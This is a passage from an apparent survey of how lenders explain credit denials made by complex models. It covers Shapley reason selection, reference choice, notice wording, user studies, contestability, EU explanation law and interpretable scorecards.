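Shanklin and colleagues report that a final rule of April 2026 removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looks neutral could count as discrimination because it disproportionately affected a protected group. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Congress had wanted notices partly to discourage such treatment, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to be able to see where they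 fell short and correct mistakes.

### Grouping related factors

Nair and colleagues' procedure at Wells Fargo is the best-documented way to turn a complex model's decision into the reasons on a notice. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The lender combines closely related factors into groups, picks an approved applicant as a reference, and computes Baseline Shapley scores by swapping whole groups between that applicant's record and the denied applicant's. The groups with the highest scores become the reasons.

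Grouping related factors keeps one problem from taking up most of the notice. In Nair and colleagues' demonstration, one declined applicant had an 86 percent probability of default. With the ten factors scored separately, the top four were the number of accounts 30 days late, the total amount past due, the age of the credit file and the number of accounts 60 days late, so three of the four reasons would have been about late payments. After grouping, only late payments and file age counted against the applicant. Balances and utilization counted slightly in the applicant's favor and inquiries made no difference, so an accurate notice would list only two reasons.

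A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores, because Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the participants, and grouping changes the number of participants. Suppose a model adds 3 points only when an applicant has a 30-day late payment, a 60-day late payment and a short history. If the lender scores the three factors separately, each gets 1 point, so the two late-payment factors total 2. If the lender groups the late payments, the group and the short history each get 1.5.

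An interaction between only two factors doesn't make a group's score differ from the sum of its factors' scores. If both factors are in the same group, that group gets the whole effect. If they are in different groups, each group gets half, whether scores are computed by factor or by group. A difference between the group's score and the sum therefore indicates interactions among three or more factors. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, grouping the other factors raised the score for file age, even though file age was in a group by itself, so the network must contain such interactions. A lender that adds up its software's separate scores will miss these shifts, which is why Sudjianto and Burakov recompute the scores for whole blocks.

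Our four-factor model has only one interaction, between two factors, so its group scores are simple sums. The choice of groups still decides the notice:

| How the lender groups the four factors | First reason | Second reason |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | Delinquency (3) | Recent inquiries (2.5) |
| Short history with high utilization | The combination (4) | Delinquency (3) |
| Short history with delinquency, as "credit history" | Credit history (5) | Recent inquiries (2.5) |
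| All together, as "credit record" | Credit record (9.5) | None |

The second row is the most faithful to the model because it keeps the whole interaction in one group. But lenders usually group factors that are correlated or about the same subject, and a short history and high utilization aren't obviously either. The grouping in the third row is more likely, and it puts half of the interaction under a heading with something unrelated. The last row accounts for the entire gap of 9.5 and so satisfies the adding-up property, but it is no more specific than "bad credit".

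When features are grouped, the group's score doesn't show which feature was responsible. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that an adverse score for revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or high utilization. For one simulated applicant, they narrowed it down from her records. Her balance was about twice the average for the approved applicants used for comparison, while her limit was about the same as theirs, which suggested that utilization was the problem. A lender needs a second step like this before it gives a reason more specific than the group.

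### Whom to compare the applicant with

The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable ways to select reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing mark, or it can use the average for all applicants instead. Other methods are acceptable, including any that gives results substantially similar to either of these.

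Both examples assume that every factor has a score of its own, as it does on a points scorecard. In our model a short history is worth 0 or 4 points depending on utilization, so there is nothing to look up. A lender can keep the two comparisons and use Baseline Shapley scores in place of scorecard points. If all sixteen possible applicants are equally common, this gives:

| Comparison | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries |
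|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the four marks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The three applicants approved by the narrowest margin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All sixteen applicants | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A two-reason notice would name delinquency and inquiries under the first comparison and short history and high utilization under the second. Under the third, three factors tie for the top two places. The second and third rows follow the interpretation's examples, so "substantially similar to either" gives lenders wide discretion in choosing a comparison.

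The second row looks as it does because everyone who barely passes has both a delinquency and recent inquiries, and the refused applicant is no worse than they are on either. She differs from them in having both a short history and high utilization.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. Besides the favorable profiles described in the third section, they consider the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant, which would show her the smallest changes that would have led to approval. They note, however, that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for every applicant would be hard to explain to customers. Another option is to measure the distance only along the factors that a person can change most easily.

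Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the first example in the interpretation uses people who narrowly passed. Notices also have an educational purpose. An applicant needs to know how she fell short of the standard, and comparing her with someone far above it is less useful for that. By this argument, the reference profile in Nair and colleagues' demonstration is too good, since its default probability is far below the cut-off.

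I find no serious objection to this as a default, but it has a cost.

A factor that the applicant shares with most people who barely passed will score close to zero and will not appear on the notice. If the delinquency was someone else's and was added to her file by mistake, a notice based on the second comparison would give her no reason to look for the error.

The choice of reference matters in larger models too. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, described in the third section, using a different set of near-passing references changed the leading reason for 32 percent of declined applicants. The most common switch, from delinquency to revolving credit, affected 11 percent, and the reverse affected 5 percent. The overall shares changed much less. Delinquency was the leading reason for 57 percent of applicants with random references and 51 percent with similar ones. A lender that monitored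 only those shares could easily overlook how many individual notices had changed.

A low score also doesn't mean that a fact was harmless. For the simulated applicant with the high balance, learning about her revolving credit raised the true log-odds of default by 1.05 once the rest of her record was known. Yet revolving credit scored −0.07 against random near-passing applicants, because their utilization was as high as hers. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish these two quantities. The first measures how much a fact reveals about the risk of default, while a reason for refusal has to explain the difference between two scores.

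### Two reasons out of four

Suppose the lender uses the reference applicant with none of the four marks, scores the factors separately and has room for two reasons. The notice will name the delinquency and the recent inquiries. Shanklin and colleagues use the same three effects to test whether Nair and colleagues' ranking suits a notice. They chose this procedure because other proposed tools come with less detail about how they work. (They note that FinRegLab has tested such tools, with different criteria for judging the reasons.)

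They first work out what the ranking maximizes. We can replace various sets of the applicant's facts with the reference applicant's. For each set, we record how far the log-odds fall and what share of the notice's reasons the set includes. With the right weights on the sets, the notice with the highest Shapley scores also has the highest correlation between these two quantities. In our example, the correlation is 0.69 for a notice citing delinquency and inquiries, and 0.43 for one citing short history and high utilization.

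The argument for this ranking is that it counts each effect once. The short history and the high utilization together added 4 points, and the delinquency and the inquiries together added 5.5. If the lender instead ranked facts by how much the log-odds would fall without each one, the short history and the high utilization would get 4 points each. Both reasons on the notice would then describe the same 4-point effect, and the notice would omit the delinquency and the inquiries. If "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap, the Shapley ranking is the right one.

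The regulation doesn't require that meaning, however. A notice doesn't report shares, and the rule against leaving out a principal reason doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect. The ranking also serves the purposes of the notice poorly. As the fourth section showed, lower utilization or a longer history would each have been enough for an approval, while the applicant would have to clear both the delinquency and the inquiries. The notice names only the delinquency and the inquiries, so it gives her no reason to check the utilization figure, even if it was wrong.

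Ranking by single changes does not always work either, as Shanklin and colleagues show with the opposite kind of interaction. Suppose a model adds a 4-point penalty if an applicant has a bankruptcy, a foreclosure, or both. For someone with both, removing either one leaves the penalty in place, so each would score zero and neither would appear in the notice. Shapley values give them 2 points each, which is much more sensible. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open and ask lenders that use the Shapley ranking to justify it.

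In the four-factor case, omitting utilization is still hard to defend. The lender would have approved the applicant if not for her utilization, so it is difficult to deny that it was a principal reason. Reversing the decision can't be the only test for a principal reason, because almost any minor flaw would pass it when an applicant narrowly missed approval. But a lender can use this test as a check after choosing its reasons, by rerunning the model without each omitted fact in turn and reconsidering any whose removal reverses the decision.

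A four-reason notice avoids the problem here because it lists all four factors, regardless of their ranking or the tie between short history and high utilization. The applicant can check every entry that mattered, but she still won't know that two of them counted only in combination, or that fixing one of those two would have been enough.

The problem also occurs with more factors, and it can be worse. Suppose six facts add 6 points only when all six are present, and four unrelated facts add 1.1 points each. The Shapley scores are 1 for each of the six and 1.1 for each of the four. A four-reason notice will list the four unrelated facts, which account for 4.4 points, and omit the six-fact interaction, which is the largest effect in the record. Correcting any one of the six would have removed all 6 points. The more factors an interaction involves, the less likely any of them is to appear on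 the notice, unless the lender has grouped them under one name.

The cut also removes everything that counted in the applicant's favor. For Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant, delinquency and file age contributed 2.27 toward refusal relative to random near-passing references, and the other four blocks offset 0.51 of that. The notice would list only delinquency and file age, which is reasonable in a statement of adverse reasons but makes the application look worse than its score.

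### Putting the reasons into words

Many lenders can start from the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first form has a checklist of 23 reasons and a blank line for others. Three of our four factors have a likely match: "limited credit experience", "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". High utilization has no match. The nearest entry is "excessive obligations in relation to income", but utilization compares debt with the credit limit. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit has a utilization of 90 percent, but the debt may be small relative to her salary.

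The appendix forbids lenders to tick the closest entry when it isn't the factor they used. In its example, a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", even though the checklist offers only "credit references". So for high utilization, the lender has to add an entry or use the blank line. This rule predates the circulars and remains in the regulation after their withdrawal.

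Even a correct match loses detail. The simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days past due, and her most recent delinquency was one month old. "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" is true of her, but also of someone who paid one bill 30 days late several years ago. The wording on another sample form, that a credit history "of making payments on time was not satisfactory", no longer indicates that a particular account is involved. Shortened to "credit history", the reason could mean a late payment, a young file or too few accounts, and "bad credit" is even vaguer. Each version is true of the applicant but applies to more people than the last, so the loss of faithfulness isn't obvious at any single step. As the wording gets vaguer, she loses the ability to find the entry and dispute it.

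Because lenders need not explain how a factor counted, a notice can also leave out whether the applicant's value was too high or too low. The same applicant's long credit history counted against her because of the interaction with utilization described in the third section. A lender could accurately print "length of credit history," but most readers would take it to mean that the history was too short, which is the reverse of what happened. Printing "too short a credit history" would be false, so the vaguer wording lets the lender avoid a false statement that readers are still likely to infer.

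Nair and colleagues would prevent such cases by requiring monotonicity wherever experts expect a factor to raise or lower the risk steadily. In their demonstration, a network with this constraint on six of its ten factors had a slightly higher AUC on new data than an unconstrained one (0.797 against 0.787). They also want predictions to change smoothly. In a tree or a banded scorecard, two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a step, and they see no way to explain to the applicant who is refused why such a small difference mattered. They accept that the steps may be small in a model that adds up many trees.

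Some factors have no adequate wording, such as the unnamed numbers that Nubank's transformer computes. If a US lender with a similar model printed "transaction history", the reason would be very close to "purchasing history", which the CFPB considered too vague in 2023. To be more specific, the lender would have to find out which payments made the difference.

The sample forms also leave the comparison unspecified. The form for scoring systems introduces its list as "the reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants", without identifying those applicants. As the table of comparisons showed, comparing with different applicants can change every reason on the list.

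The rules allow lenders to design their own forms and print more than the minimum. For our applicant, the lender could write "high credit card utilization combined with a short credit history" on one line and list the delinquency and the inquiries on separate lines. The notice would then give three reasons, one fewer than the recommended maximum, and would show the interaction between utilization and credit history, which a list of four separate factors leaves out.

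## Whether recipients can understand, correct and contest the decision

A refused applicant can use a reason to improve her position before she reapplies, to find an error in her data, or to challenge the refusal as wrong or unjustified. Each use needs different information, so a reason that serves one very well can be useless for another.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to reverse a past one. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and can expect some cooperation from the lender, whereas one who contests it suspects a mistake that the lender may prefer she doesn't find.

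| Purpose | What the applicant needs | In the four-factor case |
|---|---|---|
| Improving her position | A change that she can make and that will be enough when she reapplies | Lower utilization is enough by itself |
| Finding an error | The recorded value of every factor the model used | All four entries, and the rest of her record |
| Challenging the refusal | Evidence that the lender should have approved her by its own standards, or that it used a factor it may not use | For example, a corrected record that the model approves |

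The two-reason notice from the previous section would help the applicant find a mistaken delinquency, but it is poor advice because clearing that entry alone would not get her the loan. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes the same problem in benefit claims. Someone who is told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and lose more time and money on a second denial. The paper recommends naming every reason or at least stating that more than one applies, which would add only a few words to a notice.

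A counterfactual about utilization gives better advice but is less useful for finding errors. Huang and Grote use the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it concerned that ratio, because she could then work out that her real ratio is already low enough. The bank could find the mistake more easily and reliably by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct. Even the 291 conventional factors in Nubank's model would fit on a few pages.

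### What readers learn from explanations

All three uses assume that people understand what they read. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more faithful explanations improve understanding. They asked 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to look at a series of curves and predict which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve was random, with bumps of similar size.

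A colored overlay marked the stretch of each curve that mattered. Some participants saw it in the right place, while for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped with the right stretch. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then made 20 predictions without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy of predictions | Participants who could describe the pattern |
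|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, since nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75 percent right. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to interpret. But even a fully correct overlay helped only some people. In that group, participants tended either to do very well or to stay close to guessing, and most could not describe the rule. (A perfect score may have been impossible, because the random bumps sometimes hid the pattern.)

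The overlay showed where to look but not what mattered there. Many credit notices have the same gap. For example, "length of credit history" doesn't specify whether the history was too long or too short. Credit applicants can use some background knowledge to fill the gap, which Baer and colleagues deliberately excluded by using abstract curves. That knowledge will help applicants when the model works as they expect but mislead them when it doesn't.

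People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the same experiment, participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the overlay was fully correct. Studies that only ask people how well they understood are therefore hard to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, found that adding written explanations to charts from SHAP, LIME and similar methods raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. We can't tell from these ratings whether readers actually understood more.

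Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Baer and colleagues describe one with images, in which explanations that scored higher on faithfulness did not clearly help people predict what the AI would do. In another, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In both experiments, people could partly judge the pictures for themselves.

The type of explanation matters too. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide eight loan requests each. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and the rest saw a recommendation with an explanation based on similar cases, factors, rules or counterfactuals. Explanations based on factors did not make decisions more accurate than the other conditions. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand,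 but counterfactuals improved accuracy overall and reduced mental effort when the AI was right. However, the participants acted as loan officers, whose task differs from that of an applicant reading about her own refusal.

An explanation can make a bad model look better without containing a false statement. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 percent accurate, but predicting that everyone passes would have been 94.8 percent accurate. The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles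 of similar candidates.

People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either group given more information. Nobody worked out exactly what the model used, and only three people got part of it right.

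The experiment shows that an applicant may be worse off with a long, true but irrelevant account than with a short one. A lender trying to look transparent could easily produce such a long account without meaning to deceive anyone. The experiment doesn't show that accurate reasons mislead people, because the researchers deliberately left out any measure of which factors mattered.

### Conflicts between a model and common sense

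Understanding a reason does not by itself give the applicant grounds to challenge it. As the first section explained, Selbst and Barocas distinguish rules that are too complex to grasp from rules that are easy to state but make no intuitive sense. A simpler description may help with a complex rule, because the applicant can't object to what she can't follow. When a rule makes no intuitive sense, she needs to know why anyone should believe that the factor it uses predicts default, and simplifying the rule further won't tell her that.

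Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, credit Selbst and Barocas with the most detailed account of how explanations help people challenge decisions. On this account, people compare the explanation with their intuitions. Suppose LIME indicates that a loan applicant would have a better chance if she asked for a larger loan. That seems backward to her, so she concludes that something is wrong with the model and contests the decision.

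Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this gives her only weak grounds. They distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

- **The right decision in hindsight:** approve if she would in fact repay.
- **The decision her facts support:** approve if p(x) > τ.
- **The decision she received:** approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Here x is her true facts, and x̃ is what the lender has on record. The real probability of repayment among people with facts x is p(x), the model's estimate of it is p̂, and the lender's cut-off is τ. To challenge the refusal on the lender's own terms, she has to show that it differs from one of the other two decisions.

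A surprising explanation rarely shows that the model was wrong about the applicant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender refused her at a utilization of 81 percent but would have approved her at 80. If both records deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 80 percent. The LIME example is even weaker evidence. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough and her intuition is correct, the model must misjudge the probability of repayment for some similar applicant, but the error may not concern her and may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors, the nearly sufficient rules from the fourth section.

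Challenging a decision because its stated reason seems absurd assumes that the applicant's intuition about risk is right. A model that penalizes very high incomes is not necessarily wrong, since such incomes can go with irregular self-employment. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated data, an applicant's long credit history counted against her because it did raise her risk in that data, so she would have been mistaken to challenge the refusal as absurd.

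### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 25 models by the same process, and 10 of them would approve the applicant while 15 would refuse her. Whichever decision her facts support, at least 10 of the 25 models get it wrong. In general, for a model drawn at random from this process,

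probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is 40 percent in the example. The bound is correct, but it describes the lender's way of choosing a model and does not show that this refusal was wrong. It would cast just as much doubt on an approval. It also does not detect errors that the models share. If all 25 models refused her, the bound would be zero even if they were all wrong. This evidence seems strong enough to require that a person review the decision, but I would not treat it as proof that she deserved the loan.

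An applicant has a clearer case when the lender used wrong data. If she can prove the correct facts, and the model approves her with them, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. In the four-factor case, proof that her utilization was low would reverse the refusal, but proof that the delinquency belonged to someone else would not, even though the error was real. To learn in advance which corrections would change the decision, she would need what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of alternative records.

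The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that is not among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The applicant has to persuade the lender, because the lender has no model that includes that fact. Freiesleben and colleagues support her case with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

As stated, that theorem requires a cut-off of 50 percent. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 27 percent, and 100 applicants each appear to have a probability of 20 percent. It approves them all, and 20 default. New evidence then shows that half of them have a probability of 40 percent and the other half have a probability of zero. The lender now refuses the riskier 50, of whom 30 would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 30. Their total cost, however, can't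 rise. A 27 percent cut-off makes sense if a default costs the lender about 2.7 times as much as losing a good customer, and by that measure the cost falls from 54 to 30. The lender still has a good reason to consider new evidence, but the benefit is an average one, and some applicants who would have repaid lose their loans because of the evidence.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a review

Huang and Grote defend a limited role for counterfactuals. They define contestability as giving a person information that they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes demanding a review, correction or rerun. On their account, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues require enough information to overturn the decision, and this difference in standards explains much of the apparent disagreement.

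The two papers also consider different complaints. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the lender's ethical standards, while Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful in cases of discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose job applications were rejected by algorithms that used personality tests. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also had to show that his disorder had lowered the result and was not relevant enough to the work to justify rejecting him. A counterfactual that directly concerns a forbidden factor ("if you were white, we would have interviewed you") may be enough by itself.

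Ruling out discrimination requires checking many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman of color, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept a white man with the same record. Three yes-or-no characteristics give 7 combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. A lender that leaves race out of its model can't run the most direct test, which is to change the applicant's race, although the model may still use a stand-in for race such as a ZIP code.

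A counterfactual can also help someone recognize that a generally accurate model does not fit their case. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would change if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. His diagnosis is the kind of overlooked fact that Freiesleben and colleagues would accept as evidence. He can learn from the counterfactual that his diagnosis matters, provided he knows enough about diet, iron and his own condition.

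Recipients may not get the right counterfactual, since the lender can choose one that reveals nothing embarrassing. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to query the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They would limit the number of queries to protect the model and private data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access, so the two papers differ more in their assessment of counterfactuals than in their practical proposals.

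### The European standard

European law ties explanations to contesting decisions more directly than the US notice rules do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people have the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Freiesleben and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling.

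The court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should at least receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each of her factors and the ranges within which that value stayed the same.

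The Court of Justice instead held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must provide it however complex the system is.

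In the first section's terms, the explanation has to be faithful and comprehensible but need not be complete. The word "actually" rules out the false notice with four separate deductions, and the rejection of formulas rules out handing over the network's weights.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but left that judgment to the Austrian court. "With lower utilization and everything else the same, you would have passed" would fit this description. But the court said the information was mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and such a counterfactual mostly helps with the next application. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, a company could follow the suggestion and still leave the customer without grounds for a challenge.

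The court pointed out that people can already obtain a copy of their personal data under another part of Article 15, so the explanation doesn't have to let them check that data. The Austrian court had also wanted the customer to be able to verify that the explanation matched the real calculation. Although the judgment requires the explanation to be true, it does not give her the means to test it herself.

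Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. An authority that sees the formula could also check the explanation against it.

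Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to what-if access and to information about disagreement among models. Its duties to correct inaccuracies and minimize errors could be read this way, but the judgment does not establish either entitlement.

According to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. As adopted, the directive required member states to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. It also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, which gives an applicant a specific point to dispute if the model used her choice of browser.

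Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) includes credit scoring among these high-risk systems. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies instead for consumer credit. Applicants would probably lose little, since the directive requires much the same information.

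*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the AI Act's main compliance deadline for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. That deadline applies to the duties attached to the systems and does not by itself determine when people can invoke Article 86, a separate right against whoever uses the system.

None of these laws prescribes a method. Sovrano and colleagues rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act might require, and give exact SHAP values the top score for including only factors that influence the output. That is too generous as a general rating because, as the third section showed, conditional Shapley values can give a score to a factor that the model never uses. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires that drew on lawyers and other experts, participants criticized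 one method's output because it was unclear what would happen if factors other than the one it mentioned changed. One called it "too difficult for a random bank consumer".

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to understand, correct or contest decisions about them. Huang and Grote describe an influential defense of such a right by Vredenburgh (2022), who bases it on informed self-advocacy. On this view, people need to know how decisions about them are made, not only the outcomes, so that they can pursue their goals within the rules and object when a decision is wrong.

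Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue against a right to explanation because it would demand more transparency than businesses, public bodies or even good scientific practice now provide. They warn that holding algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers could make institutions work less well. Taylor adds that explanations of algorithms may ignore the context or miss what made the difference. He would focus instead on the models' effects on society, while Karlan and Kugelberg deny that the right exists. In 2025, Grote and Paulo proposed a system more like the one for medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe.

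The charge of a double standard between people and algorithms has little force in American lending. The duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s and applies to human loan officers as well as models, so a lender that wants to use an algorithm without giving reasons is asking for an exemption. The charge has more force in the case of employers and others who have never had to explain their rejections.

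An applicant doesn't need to understand a model to recognize that a delinquency is not hers. A short reason is easy to provide and useful for catching such errors. Independent testing is no substitute, because a model can pass every test and still receive the wrong person's data. It is harder to show that explanations help people work out how a model behaves in general. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many educated people learned little from fully correct explanations, and Correll and colleagues' participants failed to identify a model that used only two factors.

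Testing is better suited to questions that an individual can't answer, such as whether the model is reliable or treats groups fairly. Huang and Grote call this "justification", which by their definition concerns using the model for the whole population and is the responsibility of developers and institutions. They warn that relying on it alone would take away the individual's part in the process.

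Górski uses "justification" differently, to mean the legal and social reasons that support a decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Technical methods describe how the model reached its output. He thinks they often achieve formal compliance without giving consumers usable knowledge, so he reads the right to explanation as including a legal justification and considers justifiability the better standard for credit scoring.

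This would give the applicant a justification for a rule that makes no intuitive sense. A lender that penalizes high credit use combined with a short credit history would have to show that new borrowers who use most of their credit default more often, and that it may lawfully take this into account. The applicant could then dispute either claim, which she can't do if she is given only a factor score.

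A justification can also conceal the real grounds for a decision. The lender in our example could defend the refusal by citing the delinquency, a lawful and sensible consideration, even though the model would have refused the applicant without it. Unless she also has a faithful account of what the model did, she can't tell whether the lender is giving the real grounds or more acceptable ones.

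## Models simple enough to state their own reasons

A lender can also simplify the model instead of the explanation. A person can read and check an interpretable model's calculation, so the reasons on a notice come from the calculation that made the decision. Rudin, who argued that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, wants such models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. In lending, the case for replacing them depends on how exact the reasons are and how many good customers the simpler model would turn away.

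### Sparse scorecards

A points scorecard can use dozens of factors. A sparse one uses a handful, each with a small whole number of points. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, looks for points between −10 and 10 that minimize

average logistic loss + λ × (number of factors with non-zero points)

The logistic loss is large when the scorecard gives a low probability to what happened. A factor stays in the scorecard only if it lowers the average loss by more than λ. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but Rudin reports that the resulting scorecard tends to be inaccurate. RiskSLIM can find an optimal or nearly optimal scorecard within minutes if the number of factors is moderate.

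A short list also creates fewer chances for data errors. COMPAS, the court tool from the second section, uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of 130-item questionnaires will contain an error, compared with about 5 percent of five-item ones. Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules about age, sex and past offenses that another algorithm found. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates in data from one Florida county.

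### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives every factor its own curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here x_j is the applicant's value for factor j, f_j is a curve or a series of steps fitted to past cases, and b is a constant. A points scorecard is the special case in which every f_j consists of steps. To compare the applicant with a reference applicant r, we subtract one score from the other. The constant cancels, which leaves

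Σ [f_j(x_j) − f_j(r_j)]

Each bracket involves only one factor, so it gives the same number whatever the other factors are. Baseline Shapley gives exactly this number because every order of replacement gives it. Integrated Gradients also gives it if the curves are smooth, and replacing the applicant's value with the reference value lowers the log-odds by the same amount. The methods that gave different answers for the four-factor denial therefore agree here.

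The curve is more useful than the number. The applicant in the fifth section, who had a utilization score of 2, could not tell what paying down to 80 percent would do. If the lender shows her the curve, she can look it up.

### The denial without its interaction

Suppose the lender forbids interactions and fits an additive model to the network from the first section. If all sixteen possible applicants are equally common, the formula with the smallest squared error in log-odds is

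−8 + 2 × (short history) + 2 × (high utilization) + 3 × (delinquency) + 2.5 × (recent inquiries)

The notice in the first section, which listed four separate deductions, was false for the network but is true for this model, which does deduct points for a short history alone. But the lender has made the notice true by changing the decisions. Every applicant's log-odds differ from the network's by 1, and with the cut-off still at −1, four of the sixteen get a different answer. Two people with a delinquency, recent inquiries and only one of the other marks are now refused, and two whom the network refused now get the loan.

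A different additive model avoids these errors and matches the network's decision for all sixteen applicants. This scorecard gives 2 points each for short history and high utilization and 1 point each for delinquency and recent inquiries, and refuses anyone with 5 or more. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) also builds whole-number scorecards, designed to maximize the net benefit of the decisions.

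The scorecard is a poor guide to risk, though. It gives 2 points both to someone with only a short credit history and to someone with a delinquency and recent inquiries, while the network estimates a default probability of 0.1 percent for the first and 18 percent for the second. A lender that sets interest rates by risk couldn't use it.

The lender can instead keep the interaction and name it. If "short history with high utilization" becomes one joint factor, the network's formula is already additive:

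| Model | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries | Decisions changed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
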